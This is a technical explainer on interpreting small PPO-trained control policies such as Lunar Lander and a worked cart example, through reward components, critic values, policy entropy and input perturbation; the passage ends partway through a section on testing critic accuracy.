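# Explaining small reinforcement-learning policies with reward components, value estimates, policy entropy and input perturbation

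## How a small control policy is trained and what it makes observable

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number that scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to make high scores more likely. In deep reinforcement learning, the program is a neural network. The trained network is a policy, which is a function from sensor readings to a command or to a probability for each possible command. The policy doesn't include reasons for its commands, so an engineer who wants to know why a valve opened or an engine fired must build an explanation from the network's weights, its outputs and the code that scored it during training.

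Engineers try to explain a small control policy by splitting the reward into its components, tracking a second network's estimate of future reward, measuring how random the policy's choice of command is, and changing a sensor reading to see whether the command changes. What each method can reveal depends on how the policy was trained.

### States, rewards and values

One example is Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, in which a policy controls a simulated spacecraft that has to land on a pad. At each time step, the policy receives a state, here a list of eight numbers: horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical speed, tilt, rate of rotation, and two on/off values for whether each leg touches the ground. The policy then outputs an action. In one version of the task, the action is one of four commands: do nothing, or fire the left, main or right engine. In the other, it is two numbers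 between −1 and 1, one for the main engine's throttle and one for the side engines.

The policy receives a reward after each step. The reward rises as the lander nears the pad and slows down, and falls as it tilts. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points, each frame of main-engine fire subtracts 0.3, and each frame of side-engine fire subtracts 0.03. A safe landing adds 100 points and a crash subtracts 100. An episode is one attempt, from release to landing or crash. In Gymnasium, an episode that scores at least 200 points counts as a solution.

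The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment on. Later rewards usually count for less, because the algorithm multiplies a reward k steps away by γ^k, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its weight.

*A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definitions of three further quantities based on the return. The state value V(s) is the expected return when the lander starts in state s and follows the policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the lander first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better or worse an action is than what the policy would do on average. All three depend on the policy, so the same height and speed have a lower value under a poor policy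 than under a good one.

### One round of PPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a policy-gradient method, meaning that it adjusts the policy's weights directly to make actions with better-than-expected outcomes more likely. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes it as one of the most popular algorithms for on-policy learning, in which the training data come from the current policy's behaviour. PPO trains the policy network, called the actor, alongside a critic network that estimates the state value. The settings below come from the simulated-robot experiments in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017).

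Each round begins with the current policy running the simulation for 2,048 time steps. The policy draws its actions at random from its own distribution, while the algorithm records every state, action and reward.

Next the algorithm estimates the advantage of each recorded action. It cannot know the true advantage, so it relies on the critic and computes, for every step,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward and s′ the next state. Suppose the critic valued the lander's situation at 120 before an engine burn, the step earned 2 points, and the critic values the new situation at 125. Then δ = 2 + 0.99 × 125 − 120 = 5.75, and the step turned out better than the critic had predicted. Generalised advantage estimation, the usual refinement, also counts the differences at later steps with shrinking weights: A = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …, with λ = 0.95. A higher λ puts more weight on recorded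 rewards and a lower one more weight on the critic.

Then comes the policy step. The algorithm raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. Because it reuses the same batch many times, it could easily go too far, and PPO's distinctive feature is a limit on this. Let ρ be the new probability of a recorded action divided by its old probability (for continuous actions, a ratio of densities). The algorithm maximises the average of

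min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where "clip" holds ρ inside the stated range and ε is typically 0.2. Take an action that had a probability of 0.30. If its advantage is positive, the objective stops improving once the probability passes 0.36; if negative, once it drops below 0.24. The minimum in the formula covers the opposite case. When an update has made a good action less likely, the objective counts the loss in full.

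The limit greatly affects performance. Schulman and colleagues compared variants on seven robot tasks, using three seeds (random starting points for a run) per task. They scaled the scores so that an untrained random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 gave an average score of 0.82. Removing the limit gave an average of −0.39, largely because of a very low score on one task.

The algorithm fits the critic in the same pass by reducing the squared error between V(s) and a target. Because the target combines recorded rewards with the critic's own estimates for later states, the critic's accuracy needs a separate check against simulated returns.

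An optional last term, the entropy bonus, encourages the policy to keep its action distribution spread out so that it keeps exploring. Schulman and colleagues left it out of the robot runs and gave it a weight of 0.01 on Atari video games. How random a finished policy looks therefore depends partly on the weight chosen for this term in training.

The algorithm goes through the batch ten times in groups of 64 steps, making one small adjustment after each group, for a total of 320. It then discards the data and starts the next round. A run of one million time steps contains about 490 rounds.

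The initial weights, the sampled actions and the starting conditions of each episode all introduce randomness into training. *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks*, from the manual of the open-source training library Stable-Baselines3, warns that results may vary between runs that differ only in their random seed. An explanation that holds for one network may therefore fail for another trained the same way.

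### A network of 4,866 numbers

The policies in those robot experiments were small, with two hidden layers of 64 units, each unit connected to everything in the layer before it. Stable-Baselines3's *Policy Networks* lists the same size as the library's default for PPO when the input is a plain list of numbers. For the continuous lander, which has eight inputs and two actions, a policy network of this size has 4,866 weights and biases: 8 × 64 weights + 64 biases = 576 in the first layer, 64 × 64 + 64 = 4,160 in the second, and 64 × 2 + 2 = 130 in the output layer. A critic with the same hidden layers and a single output has 4,801.

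An agent that works from grey-scale images of 84 by 84 pixels has 7,056 inputs, none of which means anything alone. The manual's example of an image-processing front end has two layers of filters followed by a layer of 128 units. For images of this size, it would have roughly 700,000 weights and biases, not counting any layer that selects an action. By contrast, each of the lander's inputs has a name and a physical meaning, and an engineer can quickly sweep one of them through its whole range.

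In Stable-Baselines3's PPO, the actor and critic share a feature extractor by default when the input is an image. When the input is a list of numbers, the feature extractor only passes the list on, so the default actor and critic share no trained weights. A small policy's critic is therefore a separate network trained for a different task, and its output is not direct evidence of how the actor chooses actions.

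### From network output to command

When the actions are discrete, the actor produces a raw score zᵢ for each action i. A softmax turns each score into a probability by dividing exp(zᵢ) by the sum of exp(z) over all actions. Raw scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 for the lander's four commands give probabilities of about 61, 22, 8 and 8 per cent.

When actions are continuous, the actor usually outputs the mean of a Gaussian (a bell curve) for each action, and the algorithm samples the command from that curve. The curve's width, or standard deviation, often comes from outside the layers just counted. It may be one adjustable number per action, which would add two to the lander's 4,866. It may also follow a fixed schedule. In a further set of runs, with simulated humanoids, Schulman and colleagues reduced it over training from about 0.50 to 0.20. Since a Gaussian has no bounds, a sampled command can fall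 outside the permitted range, and Stable-Baselines3 clips such PPO commands to the nearest limit.

Sampling actions at random helps a policy explore during training, but a deployed controller seldom needs it. The Stable-Baselines3 documentation recommends trying the deterministic setting when evaluating a PPO policy, because it frequently performs better. In that setting, the controller outputs the mean of its action distribution, or the most probable action if its actions are discrete. The critic plays no part in selecting actions after training, so the deployed controller is often just the actor and its mean output.

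### Where the four readings come from

Whoever writes the reward code decides how finely to divide the reward into components. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Lunar-Lander-Continuous*, a version of the lander with eight inputs and two continuous actions, returns four numbers per step instead of one: crash or landing, shaping, main-engine fuel and side-engine fuel. The shaping component combines distance, speed and tilt, so an explanation in these four terms can't show whether the policy chose an action for its effect on tilt or on speed. An ordinary critic learns only the value of the total reward, so an engineer has to train additional outputs or critics to estimate the expected return for each component.

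The value estimate comes from the critic, so it is available only if the engineer saved the critic. During training, Stable-Baselines3 logs the explained variance, a rough measure of the critic's quality. It is 1 when the critic predicts the returns perfectly and 0 when the critic does no better than a constant guess.

Policy entropy measures how spread out the action distribution is. Computing it requires the actor's full output, so a controller that passes on only the mean doesn't provide enough information. The library also logs entropy, but as an average over many states, and a warning signal would require a value for each state.

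Finally, input perturbation starts at the input layer and requires only the actor. According to Gymnasium, the lander's rate of rotation is in units of 0.4 radians per second, while its tilt is in radians, so equal changes to the two numbers are not equal physical changes. The side engines stay off for any command between −0.5 and 0.5, so a perturbation that moves the command from 0.1 to 0.4 changes the network's output but not the flight.

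### Kinds of explanation

Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning distinguish intrinsic from post-hoc explanations. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) calls an explanation intrinsic when the policy is readable by design, for instance as a set of rules, and post-hoc when a method produces it after training, whether or not the policy itself is readable. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) points out that many papers use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably, while others draw fine distinctions between them.

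A network of 4,866 parameters is small, but it is not a set of rules, and changing its inputs after training is a post-hoc method. Reward components are a mixed case. Their designer can make them readable from the start, and Saulières would count a decision problem that is readable by design as intrinsic, but this does not make the policy trained on them any less opaque.

Recent surveys classify these four methods differently, and there is no agreed scheme. Saulières covers more than 250 papers and first groups methods by whether they explain the whole policy, a sequence of steps, or a single action. Explanations of single actions then fall under "feature importance", which includes input perturbation, or "expected outcomes", which includes reward decomposition and would be the natural place for a value estimate. Policy entropy fits neither heading well, since it describes neither an influence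 on the action nor a consequence of it. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) groups methods by feature, state, dataset and model, with no heading for rewards, while Qing and colleagues make rewards one of their four main classes.

Much of the literature in these surveys concerns other kinds of network. Of the 54 works that Saulières lists under feature importance, 32 produce saliency maps, which are heat maps laid over an image and cannot be applied to a list of eight numbers. Only ten works explain an action through rewards, eight of them by decomposing the reward.

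An explanation of any class can be faithful, plausible, both or neither. It is faithful to the degree that it matches what the network computes, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people. Suppose the lander fires its main engine close to the ground, and the explanation is that it was falling too fast. That would be plausible to a pilot. But if height and speed rose and fell together during training, the network may have learned to respond to height alone, and the explanation would not be faithful. An engineer can test this by holding the height fixed, changing the speed and checking whether the throttle changes.

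Cheng and colleagues describe a common test of faithfulness, in which researchers remove the inputs that the explanation marks as critical and check whether performance falls sharply, then remove the other inputs and check that it hardly changes. To test plausibility, researchers ask people. In one survey, 31 students watched saliency videos of Atari-playing agents, all of them large image-based networks. Neither user studies nor comparisons between explanation methods are well established. Among 238 papers squarely within the field, Saulières found 55 that included a user study and 55 that compared their explanations with those of another method.

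## What each reading means by definition

All four readings can be calculated exactly for a cart on a rail. The cart's position x is measured in metres from a mark. At each step the controller chooses an action a, also in metres, and the cart moves to x + a. The reward is −x² − a², which penalises both distance from the mark and large moves, and the discount factor is 0.9. The policy draws a from a Gaussian with mean −0.5x and standard deviation 0.1, so on average each step halves x.

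The example policy is good, but its corrections are slightly too weak. With the same noise, the best rule has a mean of about −0.59x. Starting from x = 2, its expected return is −6.60, compared with −6.70 for the example policy. The cart example uses no trained critic or sample averages, so any limit on a reading here comes from its definition and would remain with more training data.

### Component values add up to the state value

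The reward has a position component, −x², and a control component, −a². A component value is the expected return counted in one component only. Call the two rewards at step t p_t and c_t. Then

V(x) = E[Σ γ^t (p_t + c_t)] = E[Σ γ^t p_t] + E[Σ γ^t c_t].

The second equality follows from the linearity of expectation, which means that the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. This holds even when the quantities depend on each other, as they do here, since the cart makes larger moves when it is further away. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) proves the same identity for action values and for any number of weighted components. The components themselves can be non-linear, as long as the total reward is their weighted sum.

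For the cart, the sums have a closed form. Let S(x) be the expected discounted sum of squared positions from x onwards. The present step contributes x². The next position is 0.5x plus noise, so its expected square is 0.25x² + 0.01, where 0.01 is the variance of the noise. If S has the form px² + k, then

px² + k = x² + 0.9[p(0.25x² + 0.01) + k].

Matching the x² terms gives p = 1/0.775 ≈ 1.290, and matching the constants gives k = 0.09p ≈ 0.116. At x = 2 the position component therefore equals −5.28.

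Under this policy, a move has the same expected square as the position it leads to, 0.25x² + 0.01. The discounted control penalty therefore equals the position penalty from the next step on, which is (5.28 − 4)/0.9 = 1.42. The two component values, −5.28 and −1.42, add up to the state value of −6.70. For any position, the total is V(x) = −1.613x² − 0.245. The constant comes from the noise, which lowers the value even when the cart starts on the mark.

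The identity requires every component value to refer to the same policy. A policy optimized only for position would aim straight for the mark and have a value of −4.09 from x = 2. One optimized only for control would aim to stand still and have a value of −0.10. These add up to −4.19, which no single policy with this noise can achieve. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that an earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture, learns each component's value for the policy that is best for that component alone.

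Preprocessing can also break the identity. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), a line-by-line study of the PPO code in the OpenAI Baselines library, describes how the code divides the reward by a running estimate of the spread of the returns, then clips the result, usually to between −10 and 10. Dividing every component by the same number preserves the sum, but clipping the total can break it. For example, scaled components of −8 and −5 add up to −13, but the critic trains on −10.

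### Comparing two actions

A component value describes a state. To explain an action, an engineer compares its component action values with those of an alternative action. At x = 2, for example, the engineer can compare the policy's average action, −1, with standing still for one step. In both cases the agent follows its usual policy afterwards.

| Contribution at x = 2 | Action −1 | Action 0 | Difference |
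|---|---|---|---|
| Position, this step | −4.00 | −4.00 | 0.00 |
| Position, later steps | −1.27 | −4.75 | +3.48 |
| Control, this step | −1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| Control, later steps | −0.41 | −1.28 | +0.87 |
| Total | −6.67 | −10.03 | +3.35 |

Moving raises the position component by 3.48 and lowers the control component by 0.13, so the move is better by 3.35. The control difference is small because moving adds a penalty of 1.00 at once but avoids 0.87 in later penalties, since a cart that stands still now has to cover the distance afterwards.

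The explanation depends on which alternative action is considered. Compared with action −2, which takes the cart straight to the mark, action −1 is worse by 1.16 on position and better by 2.71 on control. Position explains why the cart moves rather than standing still, and control explains why it stops halfway rather than going all the way.

The table also shows why a component's value can be a poor guide to its importance. Of the −5.28 for position, −4 is the penalty for being at x = 2 now, which no action can change. MacGlashan and colleagues describe the general case, in which a component's value is large but nearly the same for every action, and they propose a separate "influence" metric for how strongly a component affects the choice of action.

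These comparisons describe the consequences of an action, but the actor here only multiplies x by −0.5 and uses neither reward component. The same rule would be exactly optimal for a different reward, −x² − 1.64a², so one can't infer from the policy alone which penalties shaped it. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that their method has a related limit, because component values are less closely linked to the policy's decisions when an algorithm improves its policy from recorded returns. This applies to PPO, whose advantage estimates rely partly on recorded rewards.

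An engineer can also calculate the current policy's value under different reward weights by rescaling its components. If control counted ten times as much, the value at x = 2 would be −5.28 − 14.19 = −19.47. But a policy retrained for that reward would behave differently. The best one moves the cart by only about −0.23x, and its value at x = 2 is −14.41. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that rescaling the components doesn't predict the result of optimising the policy again.

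### The split is the designer's choice

Many pairs of components add up to the same reward. A designer could move the term xa from one to the other:

−x² − a² = (−x² + xa) + (−a² − xa).

The reward at every step, the best policy and the state value of −6.70 are unchanged. The component values at x = 2 change from −5.28 and −1.42 to −7.92 and +1.22. The comparison with standing still also changes, from +3.48 and −0.13 to +3.23 and +0.13, so the control component now counts for the move instead of against it.

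Few designers would choose this split, since neither part has an obvious physical meaning. In the original split, −x² depends only on the position and −a² only on the move, which is a reason to find its explanation more useful but isn't a fact about the policy. Rewards in real tasks can also be split in many reasonable ways. MO-Gymnasium's four components for the lander combine angle and velocity, whereas MacGlashan and colleagues list them separately among nine: landing, crashing, each kind of engine, angle, position, velocity, and one for each leg. A claim that a component "mattered most" holds only for a stated list of components, because merging two of them can change the order.

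### A value ranks states, not actions

The state value is −6.70 at x = 2 and −1.86 at x = 1, so the expected return under this policy is higher from one metre away than from two. The value is also −6.70 at x = −2, where the cart has to move in the opposite direction. Since the same value occurs with opposite actions, it can't explain either action on its own.

To compare actions, an engineer needs the reward for each action and a model of the next state:

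Q(x, a) = −x² − a² + 0.9V(x + a).

Here the model is the expression x + a. With it, action −1 at x = 2 scores −4 − 1 + 0.9 × (−1.86) = −6.67, the total in the table. For a real machine, the model might be a simulator that can restart from a chosen state and apply each action in turn. Without a model, the engineer needs a critic that estimates action values, because PPO's ordinary critic estimates only state values.

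A value is also an average, so a state from which the cart always loses 6.70 has the same value as one from which it loses either nothing or 13.40 with equal probability. A falling value estimate can therefore mean that a small loss has become certain or that a large loss has become slightly more likely.

The critic's value estimate also has no natural scale. If Baselines' reward scaling divides rewards by 3, a perfect critic returns −2.23 at x = 2, where the unscaled value is −6.70. A threshold chosen for one training run may therefore be meaningless for another, even if both critics are perfect. Critic error needs separate tests.

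### Reward shaping changes values without changing the best policy

Designers often add rewards for progress, to help a policy learn before it has reached its goal. One form leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which gives each state a number, and adds

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward at every step. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this preserves the optimal policy. They also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, no other form of change is safe in general without further assumptions about the task.

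The proof is short. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) adds the shaping rewards along a run of T steps. The potential of each intermediate state appears twice, once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels, which leaves

γ^T Φ(x_T) − Φ(x₀).

If the potential is bounded and γ is below 1, the first term vanishes as T grows, leaving −Φ(x₀). This depends only on the starting state, so shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues state in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that shaping turns V(s) into V(s) − Φ(s) and Q(s, a) into Q(s, a) − Φ(s), and leaves the advantage unchanged.

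For the cart, let Φ = −x². The value at x = 2 rises by 4, from −6.70 to −2.70, while the policy and the cart's movement stay the same. The values of actions −1 and 0 both rise by 4, so the gap between them is still 3.35.

This potential is unbounded, so the standard proof needs an extra step to show that the discounted last term goes to zero. It does under the example policy, because the expected square of the position settles near 0.013. It can fail to do so only for policies that let the cart move away from x = 0 so fast that their value is −∞. With the shaping term added, the reward becomes −a² − 0.9(x + a)², and the value of those policies is still −∞. Starting from x = 2, shaping raises every finite policy value by exactly 4, so the order of policies is the same.

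A larger potential can reverse the ranking of states. With Φ = −2x², the value at x = 2 becomes +1.30, while the value on the mark stays at −0.25. A perfect critic would then assign a higher value to a cart two metres away than to one that has arrived, even though the best policy would still be to return to the mark. An alarm that treats a low value as danger would go off in the wrong place. An engineer can use a value estimate as a measure of safety only after checking every shaping term in the reward code.

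Shaping can also mislead in a component display. Suppose the designer lists F, with Φ = −x², as a third component. At x = 2, action −1 earns an immediate shaping reward of −0.9 + 4 = 3.1, and action 0 earns −3.6 + 4 = 0.4. A chart of immediate rewards would make shaping look like a strong reason to move. But later shaping rewards add 0.9 to the first figure and 3.6 to the second, so the component's action value is 4.0 for both actions and doesn't affect the comparison between them.

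The cancellation depends on the exact formula. If the designer leaves out the discount factor and uses Φ(next state) − Φ(current state), the shaping component favours action −1 by 0.39, and the guarantee no longer applies. When episodes end, every terminal state must also have a potential of zero (*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, 2026). If a cart's episode ended after ten steps and the final state kept its potential of Φ = −x², the leftover term would be −0.35 times the square of the final position, and it would differ between policies.

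The same paper notes that the guarantee still holds if the potential changes over time. A changing potential further complicates reading a critic, because copies saved at different stages of training may be on different scales.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that going round in a circle can earn shaping reward, contrary to a common simplification. A cart that moves from 2 to 1 and back earns 3.1 and then −2.6, which total 0.76 after discounting. The total is the same for every policy only over the whole future. Starting from 2, it is 4, even for a cart that repeats this circle for ever.

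The theorem concerns the best policy, which a training run may not find. For some simple learning methods, adding a fixed potential is equivalent to starting from different value estimates. *A Unified Framework* cautions against assuming that this equivalence also holds for nonlinear function approximators such as neural networks. Shaping leaves the exact advantages unchanged, so a policy-gradient update that used them would be the same with or without shaping. But PPO estimates its advantages with an imperfect critic, so shaping can lead to a different network.

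### Entropy of discrete and continuous actions

For a policy that chooses among n discrete actions with probabilities pᵢ, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

*Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues, 2020) uses this formula with PPO. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The entropy is zero when one action is certain and reaches its maximum, log n, when all n actions are equally likely. For the lander's four commands the maximum is 1.39 nats, and the probabilities of 61, 22, 8 and 8 per cent computed earlier give an entropy of 1.05 nats.

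For continuous actions, an integral over the probability density replaces the sum. The calculation for a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ begins with the negative logarithm of its density,

−log p(a) = ½ log(2πσ²) + (a − μ)²/(2σ²).

The expected value of (a − μ)² is σ², so the last term averages ½, and the entropy is

h = ½ log(2πσ²) + ½ = ½ log(2πeσ²).

The entropy of a Gaussian policy doesn't depend on its mean. With σ fixed at 0.1, the cart's policy has an entropy of −0.88 nats at x = 2, at x = 0 and at x = 1,000, a position that no training run would have included. A monitor that tracks entropy would therefore show the same value whatever happened to the cart.

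The entropy can be negative because the continuous formula, unlike the discrete one, has no floor at zero. A negative value doesn't mean less than no randomness. The value also depends on the unit of the action. If the engineer records the cart's moves in centimetres, σ becomes 10 and the entropy rises by 4.61, the natural logarithm of 100, to 3.72 nats, although the cart behaves identically. An entropy of −0.88 is therefore neither high nor low in itself, and comparing the entropies of two actuators with different units is meaningless. The entropies of several independent actions add up, so the total depends on the unit the designer chose for each.

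The formula also does not include the actuator's limits. Suppose the lander's actor outputs a mean of 1.5 for the main engine, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Almost every sample is above the permitted maximum of 1 and is clipped to full throttle. The executed command is then almost perfectly predictable, but the formula still gives an entropy of −0.88 nats.

### Which PPO libraries use a constant spread

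A Gaussian policy has the same entropy for every input if its standard deviation is a trained parameter that doesn't depend on the input. Several PPO libraries implement Gaussian policies this way.

According to the ICLR Blog Track, the network in OpenAI Baselines outputs each action's mean, while the logarithm of the standard deviation is a separate parameter that starts at 0. Each action therefore begins training with a standard deviation of 1 and an entropy of 1.42 nats in every state.

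Stable-Baselines3 has the same default. In its *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.distributions*, a network layer outputs only the mean, and the logarithm of the standard deviation is a free parameter that also starts at 0. In the manual, *Probability Distributions* instead describes a policy network that outputs both.

PFRL, another open-source library, includes a Gaussian output of this type. According to a comment in its code, the design is often used with PPO and its predecessor, trust region policy optimisation. The example in skrl's *Multivariate Gaussian model* follows the same pattern, but skrl's users write the model themselves and can choose a different pattern.

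The constant-entropy result doesn't apply to discrete actions, whose probabilities come from the network and change with the state. In Stable-Baselines3, the option `use_sde` makes the noise depend on the network's internal features, so the entropy can also vary with the state. Other policies pass the Gaussian sample through a hyperbolic tangent, which squeezes it into a fixed range. The entropy of the squeezed action depends on the mean because the curve flattens near the limits. Stable-Baselines3 has no formula for that case, so users have to estimate the entropy from samples.

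A PPO policy can have a spread that depends on the state. The ICLR Blog Track cites a comparison by Andrychowicz and colleagues in which this design and a state-independent spread performed very similarly. The choice matters much more for monitoring than for control. An engineer can check which design a controller uses by computing the entropy in two very different states. If the two values match to the last digit, the spread almost certainly doesn't depend on the state.

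### Entropy measures trained randomness

Even when entropy varies with the state, it measures how randomly the policy acts there. It doesn't measure how much training data the policy had for that state. For the cart, one can calculate what training would do to the spread. Noise with standard deviation σ costs σ² at once, through the control penalty, and 0.9 × 1.613σ² through the positions it leads to, for a total of 2.45σ². An entropy bonus with weight β adds β log σ, apart from a constant. The two pressures balance when

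σ² = β/4.90.

With β = 0.01, the weight that Schulman and colleagues used on Atari games, σ would settle at 0.045 and the entropy at −1.68 nats. For σ to settle at 0.1, β would have to be 0.049. The difference in entropy between these two policies would come from the choice of β, not from any difference in what they had learned about the cart. Without an entropy bonus, as in the robot runs, nothing in the calculation stops σ from shrinking towards zero, and its final size depends largely on when training ends.

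A policy can be random in a state it has visited many times, if two actions are equally good there. An even choice between going left and right round an obstacle has an entropy of 0.69 nats, the maximum for two actions, and more experience need not reduce it. A policy can also be nearly certain in a state far from any it has experienced. Suppose a policy gives "left" a raw score of 2x and "right" a score of 0, and training covered positions between −1 and 1. At x = 0.5 the entropy is 0.58 nats. At x = 5, far outside the training range, it is 0.0005 nats, because the score for "left" keeps growing with x.

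Sedlmeier and colleagues nevertheless propose entropy as a detector of unfamiliar states. They hypothesize that training should lower the entropy in the states it visits, because acting well usually means acting non-randomly. For the detector to work, the entropy must also stay higher in states that the policy has not visited. The formula does not guarantee this, so only experiments can show how often it happens.

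### Two measures of sensitivity

Input perturbation needs a precise output to measure. Let f(x) be the mean of the action distribution, which is also the command of a deterministic controller. The finite difference for a change of size h is

[f(x + h) − f(x)]/h,

and the gradient is the limit of this ratio as h approaches zero. For the cart, f(x) = −0.5x, and both measures are −0.5 at every position and for every h. If the sensor reads 3 metres when it should read 2, the mean command changes from −1.0 to −1.5.

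In a nonlinear network, the gradient and the finite difference can differ. For example, the policy f(x) = −tanh(x) never moves the cart by more than a metre. At x = 3 its gradient is −0.01, so the policy seems almost insensitive to position. But if the reading changes from 3 to 0, the command changes from −0.995 to 0, an average slope of −0.33. Both numbers are correct, but the gradient measures the effect of tiny sensor errors, while the finite difference measures the effect of a failure that sets the reading to zero. An engineer therefore has to choose h to match the fault of interest.

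Comparing sampled commands adds noise. The difference between two independent draws from the cart's policy has a standard deviation of 0.14 even when the input is the same, which would hide the 0.05 effect of a 0.1-metre change in x. The engineer should compare the means or reuse the same random draw.

Sensitivity also depends on the units of the input. The Baselines code rescales each input with a running estimate of its mean and variance, then clips the result, usually to between −10 and 10. If one rescaled unit corresponds to half a metre, the cart's sensitivity is −0.25 per unit instead of −0.5 per metre. A ranking of inputs by sensitivity can therefore change when the engineer switches from physical to rescaled units. Once an input has passed the clipping limit, pushing it further has no effect.

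A sensitivity also doesn't show whether the response is correct. A faulty policy with mean +0.5x, which drives the cart away from the mark, reacts to the position exactly as strongly as the policy that brings the cart back. The sign shows the direction of the response, but the engineer needs to know what the action does to tell whether that direction is right.

### Two sensors with the same reading

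Suppose the cart has two position sensors, s₁ and s₂, which always agreed during training. The mean command is now

f = −(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂).

When both sensors read x, the command is −(w₁ + w₂)x, so any weights that add up to 0.5 produce the original policy. Three such pairs give identical behaviour, returns and values throughout training. The gradients of the command with respect to the two sensors are −w₁ and −w₂, so they differ between the pairs. The table shows the mean command at x = 2, where all three policies normally output −1.

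| Weights (w₁, w₂) | s₁ rises by 0.1 | s₂ rises by 0.1 | Both rise by 0.1 | s₁ fails and reads 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | −1.05 | −1.00 | −1.05 | 0.00 |
| (0.25, 0.25) | −1.025 | −1.025 | −1.05 | −0.50 |
| (5, −4.5) | −1.50 | −0.55 | −1.05 | +9.00 |

According to these readings, the first policy ignores the second sensor, the second policy relies on both sensors equally, and the third reacts strongly to both but in opposite directions. The readings describe the networks accurately and correctly predict what each policy would do if a sensor failed. They don't show how the policies behaved in training, where the sensors never disagreed and an engineer watching only the cart could not have told the three policies apart.

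Training does not favour one pair of weights over another. The gradient for each weight is proportional to its sensor's reading, and the readings are equal, so both weights receive the same update every time. The difference between them stays at its initial value, which the random seed determines. Two runs that differ only in their seed can therefore learn the same behaviour with different sensitivities. The third pair is an extreme case because it requires starting weights 9.5 apart, which the usual small starting weights would not produce.

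Moving both sensors together removes the ambiguity, because the slope is then −0.5 for all three policies. But this slope describes the effect of position as a whole and doesn't divide it between the sensors. Shapley values do divide credit among inputs, using a fixed rule, but computing them also requires deciding what happens when the sensors disagree.

Real sensors rarely agree perfectly. If each sensor has its own independent noise, the variance that reaches the command is w₁² + w₂² times the variance of one sensor. The factor is 0.25 for the first pair, 0.125 for the second and 45.25 for the third. Because the reward penalises erratic moves, training now favours equal weights, but only weakly when the noise is small. Small differences also influence the weights of inputs that are merely correlated, such as the lander's height and speed during a routine descent. Before perturbing one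 of them alone, an engineer can check how often, and how far, the two moved apart in the training data.

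## Tests of the value estimate against simulated returns

A formula gives the exact state value for the cart. Most controllers have no such formula, and the direct way to check the critic's estimate is by simulation. The engineer restarts the simulator in a chosen state, runs the policy to the end of the episode and adds up the discounted rewards. The average return over many runs with fresh random draws is a Monte Carlo estimate of the state value, which the engineer compares with the critic's output for that state.

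The number of runs depends on how much the returns vary. If single returns have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n runs has a 95 per cent margin of about ±1.96σ/√n. With σ = 10 and a desired margin of ±1,

n = (1.96 × 10/1)² = 384.2,

so the engineer needs 385 runs. A margin of ±0.5 takes four times as many. If each run lasts 1,000 time steps, one state costs 385,000 steps and a hundred states cost 38.5 million, many times the length of a million-step training run. Some researchers go further. *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) used 2,048 runs for each of 256 state-action pairs, over half a million in total, to check the critics of a model-based training method.

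The simulation has to use the policy whose value the critic estimates, including its random choice of actions. For the cart at x = 2, the value is −6.70 with the training noise and −6.45 without it, so simulating the deterministic controller would make a perfect critic appear to be off by 0.25. The discount factor and any reward scaling also have to match those used to train the critic.

Estimating the average return takes more runs when rare events affect it. If a lander crashes in one run out of a hundred, there is a 61 per cent chance that 50 runs will contain no crash, and the average will then be too high and its margin of error too narrow. Testing many states will also make some correct estimates look wrong, because with 95 per cent margins even a perfect critic's estimates will fall outside the margin in about five states out of a hundred.

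### Explained variance and relative error

Two scores summarise the comparison over many states. Let G be the return observed from a state and V the critic's estimate. The explained variance is

1 − Var(G − V)/Var(G),

where each variance is taken over all the tested states. The mean relative error is the average of |V − G|/|G|.

Mean relative error and explained variance can disagree. A critic that always returns half the true value has a mean relative error of 50 per cent, but its explained variance is 0.75 and it ranks every state correctly. A critic that overestimates every value by 50 has a perfect explained variance of 1, because a constant error has zero variance. Relative error also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale, so a shaping term that moves the values closer to zero increases the relative error even if the absolute error stays the same.

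The scores also depend on what is used as the true value. Suppose true values vary across states with a standard deviation of 20, and single returns vary around them with a standard deviation of 10. A perfect critic then has an explained variance of only 0.80 against single returns, since no critic can predict the variation around the true values. Against averages of 385 runs, its explained variance is above 0.99. If G is PPO's own training target, which includes the critic's estimates for later states, a high score partly measures how consistent the critic's estimates are with each other.

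### An inaccurate critic can still help training

*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) tested critics from PPO and trust region policy optimisation on simulated robots. The actors and critics all had two hidden layers of 64 units. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the critic's relative error against its training target was small, even on held-out data, but its error against the returns in that data was about 50 per cent.

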